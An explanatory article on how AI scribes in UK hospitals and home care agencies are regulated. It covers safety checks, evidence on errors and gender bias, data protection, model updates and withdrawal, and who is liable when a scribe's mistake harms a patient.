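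The hospital appoints a clinical safety officer, who keeps a log of hazards. An entry for a wrong dose might list background noise as a cause and an overdose as the possible harm. As a precaution, the hospital could have the doctor check each dose against the prescribing system, and the officer could audit a sample of notes every month to see whether doctors do it. The hospital also needs a written data protection assessment.

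NHS England's supplier list collects some of this evidence, but suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that they have completed the paperwork and doesn't endorse any of them. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA to hospital boards, states that the boards remain responsible for deploying these tools safely.

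Most of these safeguards rely on a busy person reading the note properly. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Paul Lukac and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month randomised trial in California that assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two commercial scribes or to their usual way of working. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the comparison group, while Microsoft's DAX made no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about three in ten visits, and some noticed clinically significant errors.

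A saving of 9.5% on a five-minute note is less than half a minute. The UK government promoted scribes in 2025 based on more encouraging early results, including shorter appointments and more patients seen in emergency departments. A hospital that budgets for large savings might achieve them by checking the notes less.

Checking notes may also get harder as clinicians use AI scribes more. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* describes clinicians who didn't recognise their own notes, or couldn't remember the patient at the next visit. A doctor who can't remember the conversation can spot a wrong dose only if it is implausible. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* quotes a patient watchdog's warning that errors may stay in the record unless the patient notices them.

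Nobody knows how often this harms patients. The MHRA told the Health Service Journal of only five reports about scribes in the 12 months to the start of May, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. Experts had expected more, and thought many providers didn't know about the reporting system or were too busy to use it.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety problems in England, has begun a study of scribes in hospitals. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* gives summer 2027 as the expected report date. The investigators had already found that published work on scribes focused more on efficiency than on safety.

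### The same tool in a home care agency

The software firm now sells its tool to the home care agency. A care worker helps a woman with dementia to wash and take her tablets, then describes the visit aloud, and the tool drafts the record. The next worker reads it to find out whether the woman has eaten, has sore skin or has already taken her tablets.

The tool is very unlikely to be a medical device, because it only records what the worker said. If the firm added a feature that searched a week of notes for signs of a urinary infection, the tool would probably become one. The agency might not realise that the feature had changed the tool's legal status, or know to ask for a certificate.

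The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates agencies that provide personal care in England. These agencies must keep an accurate, complete and up-to-date record for each client, whether a person or a machine drafts it. According to NHS England, CQC inspectors may look at whether a provider deployed a technology safely, trained its staff and set up a way to report problems.

However, the CQC regulates the care provider, not the software. Suppose an inspector finds that the tool keeps leaving sore skin, an early sign of pressure ulcers, out of an agency's records. The CQC can make the agency fix the records or stop using the tool, but it can't make the software firm correct the product for the hundred other agencies that use it.

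NHS England's guidance covers care settings as well as hospitals, but it is written for chief information officers and their clinical counterparts, roles that a small care agency doesn't have. The agency can ask its local NHS board for help. Its staff also have less time to check drafts. A worker who makes 12 visits a day and spends three minutes checking the draft from each visit needs 36 minutes a day, and the agency may not pay for that time.

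The closest evidence comes from council social workers, who assess what care people need. For *Scribe and Prejudice?* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 councils in England and Scotland that used AI transcription. They valued the time it saved and the chance to pay more attention to clients. But one reported a summary that indicated suicidal thoughts the client had never mentioned. Some social workers spent a couple of minutes checking a draft, and others spent up to an hour.

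Interviews like these can't show how common serious errors are, but they suggest that "a professional checks the output" can describe very different amounts of checking. The Joint Committee on Human Rights makes a similar point about automated decisions in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), where it doesn't accept that having a person involved is enough for meaningful oversight.

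Some errors are invisible even to a careful reader. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested for one such error, gender bias, in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). Rickman took the real care records of 617 older people from a London council and made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped. Language models then summarised both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Since only the gender differed, any consistent difference between the summaries came from how the model treated gender.

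Google's Gemma, an open-weight model, described men's health problems more directly than women's and played down women's needs more often. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared more often in summaries about men. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of the study's measures.

Rickman didn't test whether the summaries changed anybody's care. Both models date from 2024, so the results don't show how today's frontier models behave. Still, a council that allocates care partly using summaries could give a woman less help than a man with identical needs. A care worker couldn't detect the bias by checking one summary, because it might look reasonable by itself. A software firm could detect it by repeating Rickman's test, which needs only records and a program to swap the names and pronouns. None of the rules described above specifically requires that test for a scribe.

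### Who counts as the manufacturer

In this example, the software firm is the manufacturer because it sells the tool under its own name and decides what to claim about it. Supplying the model that performs most of the tool's functions doesn't by itself make the developer the manufacturer, since the MHRA doesn't determine a product's purpose by the technology inside it. A general-purpose model with no medical purpose is therefore not a medical device, even if it can diagnose pneumonia.

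A developer can become a manufacturer by selling a health product itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched services for healthcare organisations in January 2026. Whether a feature of these services is a medical device depends on what the company claims for it. The position is less clear when a developer advertises a general chatbot's high scores on medical questions. The MHRA's test covers claims on websites and in advertisements, so a page inviting people to get their symptoms explained could count as evidence of a medical purpose, but a page reporting an exam score probably wouldn't be enough.

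Many AI scribes also let hospital staff write their own templates for notes. A consultant might add the instruction "end with the three most likely diagnoses", and the tool might comply. The MHRA says a user's misuse doesn't in itself give a product a new intended purpose, but manufacturers should design their products to prevent foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer should therefore probably have blocked the instruction. NHS England advises hospitals to agree in the contract who is responsible for templates the hospital writes.

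If the consultant's hospital sold its template and the model together to other hospitals as a diagnostic aid, it too would become a manufacturer.

Several of these boundaries may change. In September 2025, the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory group. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). In an earlier call for evidence with 761 responses, 73% disagreed that the present rules were enough to ensure safety and performance (HTN, *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). Respondents chose to take part, so the figure is a poor guide to general opinion.

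The commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, it also found that many AI products are in class I only because their manufacturers say they belong there, and it thinks some need more oversight before use. New models would start with a restricted authorisation, which the MHRA compares to a learner driver's L-plates, and would gain a fuller one by performing safely under supervision. These changes would do little for the home care agency unless the new definition covered tools like its scribe.

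### Who controls the records, and whether they can train a model

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says the hospital should be the controller of the recordings and notes, with the software firm as its processor. The developer is normally another processor, working for the firm. Under UK data protection law, the firm needs the hospital's permission to use the developer and must impose the hospital's data protection terms on it.

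If the software firm decides for itself to keep recordings and use them to improve its product, it may become a joint controller, with its own legal responsibility for that use, whatever the contract calls it. The hospital would then have to ask whether it was entitled to hand over the recordings at all.

For a patient's own care, the hospital can rely on its public task and on the exception for health and care, so it doesn't need explicit consent. Staff should tell patients about the scribe at the start of the appointment, and a patient who objects can have the appointment without it. The hospital can delete the recording once a clinician has approved the note, unless it needs the recording to monitor the tool.

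NHS England tells providers to make sure that the supplier uses patient data only for the person's care, and its guidance on AI scribes doesn't cover developing or training AI. A developer that wanted to train its next model on a scribe's recordings would therefore need its own grounds under data protection law, including the stricter rules for health data.

The duty of confidentiality, a separate body of English law, would also apply. Patients are taken to accept that their doctor will share information for their care, but hardly anyone would expect a consultation to be used to train a commercial chatbot. The developer would probably need explicit consent, special approval or properly anonymised data, and conversations about illness are hard to anonymise. For now, a safe contract would ban both the firm and the developer from training on patient data.

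The legal basis is less clear in home care, because an agency paid privately by its clients may not be performing a public task. It might instead rely on its contract with the client or its legitimate interests. The woman with dementia may be unable to decide about the recording. NHS England advises looking for somebody with legal authority to decide for her, or for evidence of what she wanted, and otherwise acting in her best interests. A scribe that listens throughout the visit could also record her husband, who isn't the agency's client. Having the worker dictate the note outside avoids much of this problem.

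A worker's own phone may be a bigger risk than the approved tool. The worker might paste notes into a personal chatbot account to tidy the spelling. The agency has no contract with the developer for that account, and some consumer services train on conversations unless the user opts out. The images that OpenAI's agents posted online in 2026 came from training data of this kind.

In the United States, a supplier may use patient records only as the health privacy law HIPAA and the supplier's contract with the provider allow. The contract can permit the supplier to remove identifying details and use the remaining data for its own purposes, which can include training AI models. HIPAA may not apply to an agency that offers only non-medical help and takes private payment.

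### What safety information the developer must pass on

The hospital can get the software firm's safety case and, if the product is a medical device, its instructions for use. It has no general legal right to the model developer's test results. The software firm has no such right under British law either, so it may have to write its safety case without knowing much about the model.

EU law gives software firms more information. A developer of a general-purpose model must provide documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own duties, and include practical details such as the acceptable uses and the types of input and output. A developer that has signed the EU Code of Practice should normally answer a reasonable request for further information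 within 14 days.

This right belongs to the software firm, not to the hospital that buys its product. A British firm that also sells in the EU should be able to get the documents and can share what its contract allows, but a firm that sells only in Britain has no clear right to them. From 2028, makers of high-risk medical AI in the EU will also have to give hospitals instructions covering accuracy, known risks and human oversight.

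Californian law requires developers to publish reports, but these focus on catastrophic risks. A hospital in Leeds can't use a report on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen to find out how often the model confuses two drug names spoken in a Yorkshire accent. The developer may not know either, since accuracy in the hospital also depends on the microphone, the speech recognition and the instructions given to the model.

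The hospital therefore has to ask for what it needs in the contract. Useful items include:

- the exact model and version behind the tool
- error rates on British clinical conversations, with results for different accents and speech disorders
- known failures that affect summaries, such as invented symptoms
- prompt notice of security breaches and safety incidents at both companies

The last item matters because a hospital might otherwise learn about an incident from the news. A large NHS trust may be able to insist on these terms, but a home care agency with 40 staff will usually have to accept the firm's standard contract. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint that reviewed AI scribes on sale to UK clinicians in November 2025, argues that even clinicians lack support for checking suppliers' claims about regulation and data.

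### When the model is updated, restricted or withdrawn

The developer of a hosted model can change it without the hospital installing anything. A new version might make the AI scribe's summaries more fluent but also make it add "consider a chest X-ray" to some notes. The MHRA expects the software firm to check again whether medical device law applies whenever it changes its product. An unwanted output doesn't automatically make the scribe a medical device, but the firm should prevent it. If the firm keeps and advertises the suggestions, the scribe becomes a medical device.

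The joint letter from July tells NHS boards to get contractual rights to manage changes "including at AI model update milestones". In practice, that should mean notice before the change, time to test the new version and a way to stay on the old one for a while.

Testing takes more work than it might seem. Suppose 2% of notes contain a serious error and the hospital wants to know whether the new version has doubled the rate to 4%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula gives the number of notes needed from each version:

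7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,140

Checking the notes at five minutes each would take about 95 hours for each version. A hospital could do this full test occasionally, but no small care agency could. It makes little sense for every hospital to repeat the work for the same update, so the software firm or a national body could test each version once, leaving hospitals to look for local problems.

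NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, advises hospitals to keep a record of which tools and versions they are using at any given time. Without that record, a hospital facing a claim three years later might be unable to show how the tool behaved on the day of the incident, because the developer may have retired the model.

The National Commission found that current rules make it hard to keep AI models up to date. It wants the MHRA to let manufacturers agree future changes in advance and to monitor devices throughout their working lives. The FDA can already approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

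Developers also retire old models. Anthropic's published policy, for instance, has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. The software firm may then have only two months to move its product to another model, test it and update its safety case. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it has to look after security itself.

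A government can cut off a model much faster. American export controls ended British access to Mythos and Fable in June 2026, and the restrictions lasted 18 days. A hospital whose AI scribe depended on either model could have gone back to typing, with longer appointments. The danger is greater if the hospital has already used the time saved to see extra patients, or let go of the staff who typed letters.

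The care agency needs a way to write and share notes without the scribe, and workers need to practise it. The agency also needs to keep its records somewhere it can still reach if the scribe stops working. NHS England recommends choosing products that let customers move their data elsewhere. Neither provider can count on compensation, because a contract may excuse the software firm if a government order caused the interruption.

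### Who pays for harm

If the doctor approves the note with the wrong dose and the patient is badly injured, the patient will almost certainly sue the hospital. NHS Resolution considers claims against the treating NHS organisation far more likely than claims against an AI developer, and its schemes cover negligent care that involves AI.

The court would apply the ordinary test for clinical negligence, under which a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way and their view stands up to logical analysis. A doctor who signed the note without reading it would probably fail this test. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that a hospital has a duty to its patients that it can't delegate, so it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a faulty tool.

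In a July 2026 statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded that English law can mostly handle harm from AI without new legislation. Courts don't have to follow the statement, but Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that they have often cited the group's earlier work. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce's view is that makers of specialised AI products may often owe a duty of care, while developers of general-purpose models will usually be less exposed to liability when harm comes from a use they couldn't foresee or that nobody tested properly.

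How much the hospital can recover then depends on its contracts. A developer may exclude liability for a customer's particular use and leave the testing to the deployer, as Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains. English law generally prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, but two businesses can agree which of them will bear the cost of a claim.

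Suppose the patient's claim costs £600,000. The hospital's contract makes the software firm responsible for errors in the tool, up to £250,000. The firm has a similar promise from the developer, capped at the £40,000 it paid in fees over the past year:

| Who bears the cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| NHS | £350,000 |
| Software firm | £210,000 |
| Developer | £40,000 |

If the developer had excluded its liability entirely, the firm would pay the full £250,000. If the firm then went bankrupt without insurance, the NHS could have to pay it all. NHS Resolution therefore advises hospitals to require suppliers to hold enough cover and to set out clearly how the hospital can recover its losses. A hospital can also ask a court to make another company contribute, but it must show that the company was liable to the patient.

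The Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised this pattern when it found that developers pass too much liability to deployers. The committee would require everyone in the supply chain to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks, with heavier duties for those who have more influence over the risk. In this case, the developer would have to deal with faults in the model, the firm with how its product uses the model, and the hospital with staff training and checking. This division is sensible, but it would be hard to apply to a wrong dose caused by background noise, a weak model and a hurried doctor together.

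The government had two months to respond to the committee. In 2025, ministers held that existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use, which is largely the arrangement the committee objects to. Narayan's October promise to legislate "wherever necessary" could extend to liability, but it came with no proposal to change the liability rules.

People within healthcare also disagree about who should be liable. According to Patient Safety Learning, some people who gave evidence to the National Commission wanted the professional using the AI to be liable, while others wanted it to be the organisation that deployed it. The commission recommends that contracts set out what the manufacturer and the provider must each do to control risks, so that front-line staff aren't left with all the responsibility. It also wants the health department to bring organisations together to make sure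 patients can get redress. The government has promised a separate response to these recommendations.

The home care agency is in a weaker position than the hospital. The NHS schemes cover NHS services, so an agency with private clients needs its own insurance. Clyde & Co warns that a policy may not make clear whether it covers losses involving AI, so the agency could end up in a dispute with its insurer after an accident. The agency is responsible for its employees' negligence, but it is less certain to have the kind of non-delegable duty that the hospital has. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court suggested that care home residents would probably be owed such a duty, and a court might extend that reasoning to a dependent client at home.

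Patients could get no compensation if nobody was careless. A negligence claim would fail if the doctor checked the note properly, the error was impossible to spot, and both companies had tested their products well. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim for injuries from a defective product without proving fault, but it generally covers software only when it is part of a physical product. A patient might therefore have a claim over a faulty scanner with AI inside it, but not over a scribe that runs in a web browser.

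New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports the Medical Protection Society's argument that this gap could leave clinicians with all the legal responsibility for defective AI. The society defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in moving liability to manufacturers, but its reading of the 1987 Act matches the taskforce's.

A new EU directive on product liability covers software and AI, and applies to products put on the market after December 2026, according to the law firm Weightmans. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, provisionally proposes a similar change. Its proposals in *Product liability* would include AI systems delivered over the internet in the definition of a product. They would also help patients who can't examine the model, because courts could presume that a product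 was defective if proof was exceptionally difficult, unless the company showed otherwise.

The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Parliament would then have to pass a law. Until it does, a patient injured by a scribe's mistake will usually have to prove that somebody was careless.
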